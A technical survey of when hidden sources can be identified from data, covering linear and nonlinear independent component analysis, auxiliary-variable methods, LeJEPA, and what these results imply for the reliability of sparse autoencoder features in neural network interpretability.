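# Identifiability of sparse latent variables under nonlinear mixing, and what it implies for sparse autoencoder features

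## What does it mean to recover hidden sources "up to permutation and scaling"?

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for its parameters. Identifiability is an old question in fields that explain measurements by hidden variables. Psychologists explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, engineers separate the voices in a recording, and neuroscientists look for the sources of the brain signals measured at the scalp. In each case, researchers want to interpret the hidden variables in the model they fit. If a quite different set would fit the data equally well, they have little reason to trust that interpretation.

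The same question now comes up about artificial neural networks. To understand what goes on inside a network, researchers often train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its internal activity. The SAE breaks each pattern of activity into a few "features" from a set of thousands, and people then label, monitor and edit these features. Identifiability here is about whether a different set of features would have worked just as well, and the relevant theory began with much simpler mixtures.

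### Models that no data can tell apart

A vector of sources z = (z₁, …, z_d) comes from a probability distribution, and a mixing function g turns it into an observation x = g(z). An analyst sees many values of x, but neither z nor g. In the simplest case the mixing is linear, x = Az, and each column of the matrix A holds the effect of one source on every coordinate of x.

Fitting such a model means choosing a mixing function and a distribution for the sources. Two choices are observationally equivalent if they give x the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable when no two different parameter values are observationally equivalent. Its simplest example of failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution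 with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 10 and σ = 20. A million tosses would give a precise estimate of the ratio, but they could not determine μ or σ separately.

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) describes identifiability using transformations T of the latent space that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. For any such T, every latent z that could have produced an observation has a counterpart T(z) that explains it equally well. We can therefore determine how identifiable a model is by listing these transformations.

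### Why order and scale stay open

Some of these transformations are always on the list. Suppose a matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3) mixes two sources into two sensor readings. When the sources are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, the readings are 1·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 3) = (4, 7).

A second analyst lists the sources in the other order, measures z₂ in units half as large, and flips the sign of z₁. The source values are now 4 and −1. The columns change to compensate, to (0.5, 1.5) and (−2, −1), and the sensors still read 4·(0.5, 1.5) − 1·(−2, −1) = (4, 7). This works at every moment, and for every permutation matrix P and every diagonal matrix C without zeros on its diagonal, because

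Az = (APC)(C⁻¹P⁻¹z).

More data do not determine the order or scale of the sources, and neither do the main assumptions in this subject, independence and sparsity. If the original sources are statistically independent, so are the reordered and rescaled ones. If z₁ is zero, its rescaled copy is zero too, so sparsity is also preserved. Analysts usually set the variance of each source to one, but as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, this is a convention, and it still leaves each source's sign undetermined.

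This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, because each recovered variable still follows only one source. Blending the sources does more damage. For example, the new variables could be the sum and difference of the two sources, 3 and −1, with columns (1.5, 2) and (0.5, −1). The sensors still read (4, 7), but each new variable now combines both sources. Whether data can rule this out depends on what the analyst assumes. If the sources are independent normal variables with equal variance, so are their sum and difference, and no data can distinguish the two accounts. If the sources are usually zero, the blend looks less plausible, because it turns z = (0, 2), which has one active variable, into (2, −2), which has two. Most identifiability theorems rely on assumptions that exclude such blends and leave only reordering and rescaling.

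When the mixing can be nonlinear, each source can be recovered at best up to an unknown invertible function, rather than an unknown scaling factor. For example, replacing z₁ with its cube leaves the observations unchanged if the mixing function first takes the cube root.

### Grades of identifiability

Theorems differ in how much ambiguity they leave. The table runs from the weakest guarantee to the strongest, with ẑ for the recovered variables.

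| Remaining ambiguity | Relation to the true sources | What one recovered variable reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary invertible map | ẑ = T(z) | Possibly every source, in any way |
| Linear map | ẑ = Mz, with M invertible | A weighted sum of sources |
| Mixing within blocks | Each block of ẑ is an invertible function of one block of z | Sources from a single block |
| Separate function on each source | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(zⱼ), a different j for each i | One source, on a distorted scale |
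| Permutation and scaling | ẑᵢ = cᵢzⱼ, a different j for each i | One source, in unknown units |

General deep generative models belong in the top row. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes their ambiguity as all smooth maps with smooth inverses. For probabilistic principal component analysis, where the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian, the ambiguity is limited to rotations.

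Linear identifiability is already useful, because a weighted sum of the recovered variables can predict a source whatever the matrix M is. But it doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning. Recovery by blocks suits variables that belong together, such as the coordinates of an object's position. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes block recovery as identifying causal modules rather than individual variables.

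The rows are only partly ordered by strength. Recovery up to permutation and scaling implies every row above it, and a separate function on each source is the block guarantee with blocks of size one. But neither the linear nor the block guarantee implies the other, because a linear map can mix sources from different blocks, and the function within a block can be nonlinear. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) works out a partial order of this kind and shows how an extra assumption can strengthen a result. For instance, if the true mixing function and the fitted decoder are both polynomials of the same finite degree, the unknown function on each source reduces to a scale factor and a shift.

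That work uses "affine identifiability" to mean recovery up to permutation, scaling and shift. But *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses "affine" to mean recovery up to any invertible linear map plus a shift, which is a much weaker guarantee.

### Uniqueness, estimation and truth

All these grades of identifiability assume unlimited data, and they are properties of the model rather than of any method of fitting it. Even when a proof shows that only one set of sources fits, a method can fail to find that set because the optimiser stops at a poor solution, the sample is too small, or the fitted function is too simple to express the answer. Conversely, an algorithm may return the same answer every time for a model that is not identifiable, because its starting point always leads it to the same one of many equivalent solutions.

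Whether the answer is true is a further matter. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give the two properties separate definitions. A representation is statistically identifiable if any two optimal solutions of the training problem, f and f′, agree up to a simple transformation h and a small tolerance ε:

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

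It is structurally identifiable if every optimal solution f matches one particular hidden variable u that took part in generating the data:

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

The structural property implies the statistical one, but the converse fails. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to data that do not lie on one. If y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone who fits a line to enough data will get y = x − 1/6. This answer is unique and reproducible, but it is not the process that produced the data.

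This difference is easy to overlook in independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers sources by assuming that they are statistically independent. Pierre Comon's founding theorem of 1994 compares two decompositions of the same data into independent parts. It applies to the true sources only if the data really came from a linear mixture of independent sources. That premise is reasonable for voices recorded in a room, but it is a hypothesis for the activations inside a neural network.

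### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network turns each input into activation vectors, one list of numbers per layer. Write h for the vector at some chosen layer. Much work on the meaning of these vectors starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

where each property of the input, such as being in French, has a fixed direction wⱼ and a strength fⱼ. Superposition is the representation of more features than the layer has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up some of the others.

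A nonlinear decoder can recover features that share a dimension surprisingly well when the features are rare. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The decoder takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂. It is wrong only when both features are 1, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, it explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains at most half, however rare the features are.

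An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by exploiting this rarity. In the standard form that Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe, with the symbols changed to match those above, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

ẑ = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dẑ + b′

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(ẑ)

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W, adds an offset b and applies a nonlinearity σ that sets most entries to zero, giving the sparse code ẑ. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector as a weighted sum of the columns of the dictionary D, called atoms, with the entries of ẑ as coefficients. Training minimizes both the reconstruction error and a penalty S, often the sum of the absolute values of the code, with λ setting the balance between them. The TopK variant doesn't need this penalty because its σ keeps only the k largest entries. Here, a feature is an atom together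 with its coefficient.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 atoms on activation vectors of 768 numbers, and allows at most 40 nonzero coefficients per code. With more atoms than dimensions, the equation h = Dz has infinitely many solutions z, and only sparsity can single one out, provided the dictionary meets certain conditions. The permutation and scaling ambiguities remain, because training can number the atoms in any order, and doubling an atom while halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Requiring atoms of length one and nonnegative coefficients settles the scale and sign but leaves the order arbitrary.

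### What an SAE might recover

The whole path from the world to an SAE feature has several steps:

latent variables z → data x → activations h → SAE code ẑ

The mixing function g produces the data, the network computes the activations h from the data, and the SAE's encoder computes the code from h. The SAE receives only h, so it has to unmix the combined effect of g and all the network's layers up to that point. Saying that it has found the "true" features is ambiguous, because they could be true of several things.

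The hidden sources might be variables of the world, such as the language of a document or the position of an object. An SAE can recover these only if the network represents them in a form that a sparse linear dictionary can express. There may also be more than one correct list of sources. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electric circuit with a temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. Since V = IR, and R depends on T, only two of the four can vary freely. A feature that tracks voltage is correct, but a list without voltage loses no information, and we can't tell from the representation alone which level of description is right.

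They might instead be directions in the activations (the wⱼ of the linear representation hypothesis), regardless of what those directions correspond to outside the network. This is a claim about the geometry of h.

Or they might be the units the network computes with, meaning quantities that later layers use. People who use SAEs to explain or steer a network usually need this, but it does not follow from the geometry. An atom could line up perfectly with a direction for French that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and they put identifying a direction on a different level from establishing its causal role in behaviour. Evidence for a causal role has to come from intervening on the network.

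### Scoring agreement

When two SAEs are trained from different random seeds, the order of the atoms in their dictionaries, D and D′, is arbitrary. Atom 17 of D need not resemble atom 17 of D′, so any comparison has to start by pairing the atoms. The usual procedure computes the cosine similarity of every atom of D with every atom of D′ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), then finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can do. Choosing the best partner for one atom at a time can give a much worse matching. For example, if D and D′ have two atoms each, the first atom of D might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the atoms of D′, and the second 0.85 and 0.1. Matching the first atom at 0.9 leaves the second with 0.1, for an average of 0.5, while the other matching averages 0.825.

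That average is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For two dictionaries of K atoms each, Song and colleagues define it as

MCC(D, D′) = max over matchings of (1/K) Σ |⟨dᵢ, d′ⱼ⟩| / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖),

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. The absolute value removes the sign, the division removes the length and the matching removes the order, so the score reaches 1 exactly when the dictionaries agree up to permutation and scaling. With a second trained dictionary as D′, the score measures agreement between runs. With the known dictionary of a synthetic data set as D′, it measures recovery of the truth. It is the same formula, and the two numbers are easy to confuse.

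*ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes an older version from the ICA literature, which correlates the values of the recovered variables with those of the sources over many samples and matches them in the same way. Rank correlation extends this to recovery up to a monotonic function of each source. For linear identifiability, researchers fit a regression from the recovered variables to the true ones and report R², the share of variance explained. Any invertible linear transformation of the true variables gets a perfect R², so a high value doesn't show that individual coordinates were recovered. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) calls R² a metric for predictability, not identifiability.

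The correlation version of MCC can be high even when recovery is poor. Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 when the true sources are strongly correlated, even if every recovered variable blends all of them. Small samples also inflate it, because the best of many candidate matches will correlate well by chance. In one of their tests, with half as many recovered variables as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. Their analysis gives a chance level of the order of √(2 log m / n) for m variables and n samples, which is about 0.2 for 4,096 variables and 400 samples, so the inflation depends heavily on the setting. For cosine similarity between atoms, the number of dimensions replaces the number of samples, so random dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.15. Atoms fitted to the same data will resemble one another more than random ones do, but a score of 0.8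 is still far above chance.

Two SAEs can have similar dictionaries but use their atoms on different inputs, so Nelson and colleagues also compare supports, the sets of positions at which a code is nonzero. After matching the atoms, they divide the number of positions active in both codes by the number active in at least one. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, while the overlap of supports was 0.40. With 40 active features per code, an overlap of 0.40 means that the two codes share roughly 23 features.

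On synthetic data, they could trace the source of such a gap. An SAE variant that allows negative coefficients learned dictionaries with a similarity of 0.94 between runs, but the supports overlapped by only 0.49. When the researchers kept those dictionaries and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.91. So the dictionaries nearly determined the codes, but the SAE's one-step encoder failed to find them.

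## When does statistical independence identify the sources?

Independence is the oldest assumption for ruling out blends of the sources. Two sources are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, so that p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). Independence is almost always enough to recover the sources up to permutation and scaling when the mixing is linear. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence alone is never enough, and identifying the sources also requires either extra information about them or a restriction on the mixing.

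### Whitening leaves an unknown rotation

Suppose d independent sources produce d observed variables, x = Az, where A is invertible. We can center the data so that every source has mean zero, and because the scale of each source is arbitrary, we can also set its variance to one. The covariance matrix of the data is then E[xxᵀ] = AAᵀ. Whitening the data, which means multiplying it by V = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2), gives y = Vx, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The remaining mixing matrix, VA, is orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the sources.

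Covariances cannot determine this rotation, because for any orthogonal matrix U, the coordinates of Uy are also uncorrelated and have variance one. In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) say that whitening solves half of the problem, because A has d² entries and an orthogonal matrix has only d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. With two sources, whitening reduces four unknowns to one angle.

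The shape of the distribution determines whether we can recover that angle from the data. Suppose first that each source is uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it variance one. The pairs (z₁, z₂) then fill a square evenly. Linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of A, and whitening turns it back into a square whose edges are tilted by the missing angle.

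Now suppose both sources are Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points therefore looks the same after any rotation, so even unlimited data contain no information about the angle.

The fourth moment shows the same contrast in numbers. Every combination y = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ has variance one, whatever the angle. For the uniform sources,

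E[y⁴] = 3 − 1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is 1.8 when y equals one of the sources and rises to 2.4 halfway between them. For Gaussian sources it is 3 at every angle. An analyst with uniform sources can therefore search for the directions in which the fourth moment is furthest from 3. Many ICA algorithms work in roughly this way, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

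### Comon's theorem and where it comes from

Comon's theorem generalizes this observation. It concerns two models of the same data, x = Az and x = A′z′. If both matrices are invertible, the sources within each model are independent, and at most one source in each model is Gaussian, then z′ equals z up to permutation and scaling (as stated in Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*).

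The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found in the 1950s. If two weighted sums Σaᵢzᵢ and Σbᵢzᵢ of independent variables z₁, …, z_d are independent of each other, then every zᵢ with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

To derive Comon's theorem from this, we write z′ = Bz, where B = A′⁻¹A. If column j of B has nonzero entries in two rows, then two of the recovered variables contain zⱼ. Since these variables are independent, zⱼ must be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore appears in exactly one recovered variable, and no two of these sources share one because B is invertible. This leaves one recovered variable for the Gaussian source, if there is one. The Gaussian source cannot appear in any other recovered variable, because that variable would then be correlated with the one left for the Gaussian source. So B has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column,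 which makes it a permutation with scaling.

For two sources with smooth densities, a short calculation shows why the Gaussian is the exception. It is a special case of a proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues. After whitening, the sources are u = cy₁ + sy₂ and v = −sy₁ + cy₂, where c and s are the cosine and sine of the unknown angle. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the sources' densities, so that

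log p(y₁, y₂) = ℓ₁(u) + ℓ₂(v).

If y₁ and y₂ are also independent, this must be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, and its mixed second derivative is zero:

cs[ℓ₁″(u) − ℓ₂″(v)] = 0.

Unless the angle is a multiple of 90°, ℓ₁″(u) must equal ℓ₂″(v) for all values of u and v. Since u and v vary separately, both second derivatives are constant. The log-densities are then quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem gives the same conclusion without assuming smooth densities, so it also covers the uniform example.

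If several sources are Gaussian, an analyst can still recover all the non-Gaussian sources, but the Gaussian ones remain mixed with one another. Sources can also be identifiable from noisy observations. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, calls a source Gaussian-free if it cannot be written as another variable plus independent Gaussian noise. He proves that such sources are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift if the columns of A are linearly independent, even when the observations include added Gaussian noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix.

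### More sources than observations

The columns of the mixing matrix cannot be linearly independent when there are more sources than observed variables, as in superposition. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this overcomplete version of ICA, with noise added, is close to a probabilistic form of dictionary learning. In this setting, identifying the mixing matrix does not guarantee that the source values can be recovered.

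The columns of A are still identifiable. The main theorem comes from a 1973 monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, and Forré gives a full proof. It applies when the same data has two representations, x = Az and x = A′z′, each with independent, non-constant sources and a matrix with no two parallel columns. Every column of A is then either parallel to a column of A′ or corresponds to a Gaussian source. If neither representation has Gaussian sources, A and A′ have the same columns up to order and scale, so the number of sources is also the same.

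Knowing the columns does not always determine the sources' distributions. For example, if there are four directions in a plane and each source contains some Gaussian noise, we can move a little of that noise from some sources to others without changing the covariance of x. This is impossible if the sources have no Gaussian component.

The values of the sources are a separate problem, even when A is known exactly. Suppose that three sources produce two observations, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

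x₁ = z₁ + z₃
x₂ = z₂ + z₃

The observation (1, 1) could come from z = (0, 0, 1), from z = (1, 1, 0), or from any other point on the line through them. No linear map from two numbers to three can undo the mixing, because its outputs always lie in a plane. For uncorrelated sources with variance one, the best linear estimate of z at this observation is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and over all observations it explains two thirds of the variance of each source.

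In general, when the columns span the observation space, the best linear readout explains an average share of each source's variance equal to the number of observations divided by the number of sources. If 4,096 uncorrelated sources were mixed into 768 dimensions, the sizes in the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, that average would be about 19%. Recovering the sources therefore requires a nonlinear step with an extra assumption such as sparsity. In the small example, sparsity would favour (0, 0, 1).

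Finding the columns is also harder in practice than one might expect from the theorem. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja estimated 240 basis vectors from 14,000 patches of natural images, each with 63 dimensions. They used a shortcut that only keeps the vectors nearly orthogonal, because exact likelihood methods were too slow. The vectors resembled those from slower methods, which is encouraging but far from proof that the shortcut finds the unique answer.

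### Independent components from any data

With nonlinear mixing, uniqueness fails much more badly. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen, extending an idea of Darmois from 1952, showed how to turn practically any data into independent components. The method only assumes that the variables have a joint density:

1. Replace x₁ by its rank within its own distribution, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This is uniform between 0 and 1.
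2. Take all the data points that share the same value of x₁, and rank x₂ among them: y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). Within every such slice, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Since its distribution is the same in every slice, it is independent of y₁.
3. Rank x₃ among the points that share both x₁ and x₂, and continue in this way until there are d independent variables.

The original data are a function of these ranks, so the ranks are legitimate sources for some nonlinear mixing function. But they need not have anything to do with the true sources. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that we observe x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. When x₁ is at most 1, working through the steps gives

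y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

Like the true sources, these two variables are exactly independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources. The sources (0.2, 0.6) give y = (0.32, 0.25). Reducing z₂ to 0.2 with z₁ fixed changes both components, giving y = (0.08, 0.5). The mixing in this example is linear, and an analyst who knew that would recover z₁ and z₂, but one who allows nonlinear mixing has no reason to prefer them to y₁ and y₂.

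The choice of starting variable is arbitrary too. Before step 1, the analyst could replace x₁ with almost any smooth function of the data, and the procedure would make that function, suitably rescaled, an independent component. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), call this absurd because any observed variable could count as a source. Knowing the distributions of the true sources would not help, because we can transform each yᵢ separately to have any distribution we like.

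Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja also give a local explanation, which they credit to Lin. Near any point, a smooth mixing function is approximately linear, and independence constrains the local matrix without fully determining it. If the mixing is linear, this matrix is the same everywhere, so constraints from two different points can be combined to determine it. Nonlinear mixing has a different matrix at each point, so the constraints can't be combined this way.

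### Rotations that change with the radius

Another counterexample mixes the true sources. It converts each source to a standard Gaussian variable, nᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(zᵢ)), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution of zᵢ and Φ is that of the standard normal. It then rotates (n₁, n₂) and undoes the conversion. Rotation does not change the joint distribution of n₁ and n₂, so the result has the same distribution as the original sources. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, use this construction to explain that non-Gaussian sources no longer help because a nonlinear model can always make them Gaussian first.

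The rotation angle can even be any smooth function α(r) of the distance r from the origin. Each circle of radius r around the origin then rotates rigidly by α(r). Since the density is constant on each circle, the distribution stays the same, and the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) rotates each point by α(r) = πr, which turns straight lines through the origin into spirals. If n₂ stays at zero and n₁ takes the values 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the rotated point moves through (0, 0.5), (−1, 0), (0, −1.5) and (2, 0). Changing one source now moves both coordinates, in a direction that depends on the starting point.

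Such scrambling can also be local. Buchholz and colleagues describe an example in which the sources are spread uniformly over a cube and the rotation is confined to a ball inside it, fading smoothly to zero at the ball's surface. The correct and scrambled solutions agree everywhere outside the ball, so even if we knew the true source values for every observation there, the data would not determine those inside. The ball and the function α can both be chosen freely, so there are infinitely many such solutions, and applying several of these rotations in a row produces more.

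### Restricting the mixing function

One way to make the sources identifiable is to allow fewer mixing functions. Most of the useful restrictions concern the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, whose columns show how the observations respond to a small change in each source. The table shows what independence alone can identify for several classes of mixing function.

| Class of mixing functions | Restriction | Are the sources identifiable? |
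|---|---|---|
| Linear | J is constant | Yes, with at most one Gaussian source |
| Post-nonlinear | A linear mixture, then a separate function on each observation | Yes, under weak conditions on the mixture and the sources |
| Conformal | JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity at each point | Yes, with at most one Gaussian source and mild conditions on the densities |
| Orthogonal Jacobian columns | JᵀJ is diagonal | Only a local result |
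| Volume-preserving | det J = 1 | No |
| All smooth invertible functions | None | No |

A post-nonlinear mixture has the form xᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ), where fᵢ distorts a linear mixture of the sources. Taleb and Jutten proved in 1999 that the sources are usually identifiable up to permutation and scaling, as in the linear case. This requires the observations to mix the sources. If x₁ contained only z₁, the distortion f₁ could not be separated from the scale of z₁. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja consider the model reasonable for sensor distortion but a somewhat arbitrary restriction elsewhere.

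A conformal map preserves angles, so a small square may grow, shrink or turn but stays nearly square. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that two sources mixed by such a map are identifiable up to a rotation if the map's value at one point is known. Buchholz and colleagues removed the remaining rotation and extended the result to any number of sources. The recovered sources match the true ones up to order, sign, shift and one common scale.

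The identifiability result for conformal maps covers few mixing functions when the sources and the data have the same dimension and it is at least three. Liouville's theorem shows that the only conformal maps in this case are combinations of shifts, rotations, scalings and inversions in a sphere. The class is much larger only if the data lie on a curved surface in a space with more dimensions than there are sources, as images might. The identifiability result also covers that case.

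Requiring the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal is a weaker condition. Changes in different sources must move the observations in perpendicular directions, but the amounts can differ. Training variational autoencoders (VAEs), a common type of deep generative model, tends to favour this property, so this class of mixing functions is of practical interest.

For this class, Buchholz and colleagues prove only that no one can gradually deform the true solution into a false one within the class, if the solution stays fixed near the edge of the source distribution. This excludes the radius-dependent rotations, but separate false solutions could still exist, and some do. For example, we can describe points from a round cloud in three dimensions by their radius, latitude and longitude, which are independent and have perpendicular effects. The same is true if we measure latitude and longitude from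 a different pole, but the new angles are blends of the old ones. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exceptional and that typical mixtures in the class are identifiable.

Requiring the mixing to preserve volume is far too weak to identify the sources. It imposes one equation on J at each point, while conformality in d dimensions imposes d(d + 1)/2 − 1. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to a rigid solid, which we can only shift and turn, and volume-preserving maps to an incompressible fluid, which we can also stir. They prove that false solutions exist for every smooth source distribution with a bounded gradient, even if the analyst knows that distribution. Another restriction, that each source affects only some of the observations, leads to a different kind of identifiability result, based on sparsity.

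### Using time or an auxiliary variable

The other way out is to know more about the sources. Time series show how this works in the linear case. After whitening, the sources are z = Wy for an unknown orthogonal matrix W. Now compare y at one moment with y a little earlier. The covariance matrix between the two, made symmetric, is

C = WᵀDW,

where D is diagonal and contains the autocovariance of each source, its covariance with its own earlier value. The eigenvectors of C are the rows of W. They are unique up to sign and order if the autocovariances all differ, so Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja can recover even Gaussian sources this way. If two sources have the same autocovariance, the rotation between them stays unknown at that time lag.

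For nonlinear mixing, the general approach uses an auxiliary variable u that we observe along with x. It might be the time segment in which an observation occurred, a class label, or the previous observation. The sources no longer have to be independent overall, only for each value of u:

p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · p₂(z₂ | u) · … · p_d(z_d | u).

This formula is not enough on its own. If u had no effect on the sources, we would be back at the counterexamples. The distributions must also change with u in sufficiently different ways, which is the variability condition. Its exact form is easiest to see in a model where each source follows an exponential family,

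pᵢ(zᵢ | u) ∝ qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(λᵢ(u)Tᵢ(zᵢ)).

Here Tᵢ is a fixed function of the source and λᵢ(u) is its weight. For example, a zero-mean Gaussian whose variance σ² varies with u has T(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²).

The density of x also contains the Jacobian of the mixing function, which is what makes the nonlinear problem hard. But neither the Jacobian nor qᵢ depends on u. When we compare the log-density of the same x under two values, u and u₀, both cancel:

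log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)]Tᵢ(zᵢ) + constant.

The constant depends on u and u₀ but not on x. The left side depends only on the data, so any other model that fits must produce the same value from its own sources ẑ. Now collect d + 1 values of u, with u₀ as the baseline, and arrange the differences λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀) in a d × d matrix. The variability condition requires this matrix to be invertible. Solving the equations then gives

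T(z) = M T̂(ẑ) + c

for some matrix M and vector c, so the nonlinear ambiguity has shrunk to a linear one between the transformed sources. Under further conditions on the shape of the functions Tᵢ, M can only permute and rescale.

For example, two Gaussian sources meet the condition if their variances are (1, 1) in one segment of time, (4, 1) in another and (1, 4) in a third. The matrix of differences is then diagonal, with 0.375 in both diagonal positions, so it is invertible. If the variances were instead (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the two columns of the matrix would be equal. The cloud of points would be round in every segment, and the spiral from the earlier counterexample would leave all three distributions unchanged. When the variances change independently, a rotation would tilt or twist the elongated clouds and so change the observed distributions. Even then, a model of this kind may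 determine only the square of each source, leaving its sign undetermined at each observation.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extends the idea beyond exponential families. Its condition concerns the first and second derivatives of the conditional log-densities, of which there are 2d. At each point z, there must be 2d + 1 values of u for which the changes in these derivatives, relative to the baseline, are linearly independent.

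Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses this subtraction. They cut a time series into segments and train a neural network to classify which segment an observation came from. With enough data, the classifier's log-odds between two segments approach the difference in log-density above, up to a constant. Since the last layer computes the log-odds as weighted sums of its inputs, those inputs must be a linear transformation of T(z). One can then try to undo this transformation with ordinary linear ICA.

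The identifiable VAE (Khemakhem et al., 2020) learns a full generative model instead. A standard VAE assumes that its latent variables follow one fixed Gaussian distribution, so it has all the rotational ambiguity described above. The identifiable version lets that distribution depend on u, as in the exponential-family model, and trains an encoder and a decoder together.

Dependence over time can also identify the sources, even without segments. In 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka proved identifiability for sources whose statistics stay constant but whose values depend on their own past. Each source is then recoverable up to a monotonic function. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that time lags add constraints, because true sources are independent of one another across every lag as well as at the same moment. The theorem requires the dependence on the past to be sufficiently non-Gaussian, because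 Gaussian sources that share the same dynamics keep their rotational symmetry over time.

These conditions are hard to meet for a language model's activations. We could use document type as u, but the features would have to be independent within each type. The theorems also assume that x determines z, and usually that there are as many sources as observed variables. In a layer with superposition, x determines z only if some other property, such as sparsity, limits which combinations of features occur.

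Even where the theory applies, training may not reach the answer. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives the number of samples that learning with an auxiliary variable should need for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ∝ (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where Δ measures how much the source distributions vary with u. Simulations matched the predicted effects of d and Δ closely. But halving the error should take four times as much data, which means that the error should fall as n^(−0.5), and in Jiang's trained networks it hardly fell at all. The first configuration with any decline had an exponent of −0.0014. Jiang attributes this to optimisation rather than to the theory, but either way, more data did little to bring these networks closer to the true sources.

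### Gaussian latents and LeJEPA

Gaussian sources are the one case that linear ICA excludes, but they are useful for a more modest goal. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns by matching the representations of two related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, without reconstructing the inputs. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025, also pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution. This prevents the network from matching representations by giving every input the same one.

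Klindt and colleagues prove when this recovers the latent variables up to a rotation. They assume that z is a vector of N independent standard Gaussians, and that the latent vector behind the second input is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two. An unknown function g turns both into observations, and the network f maps those to representations. Write r(z) = f(g(z)) for the combined map. Among all maps for which r(z) is standard Gaussian,

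E‖r(z′) − r(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N,

with equality exactly when r(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q.

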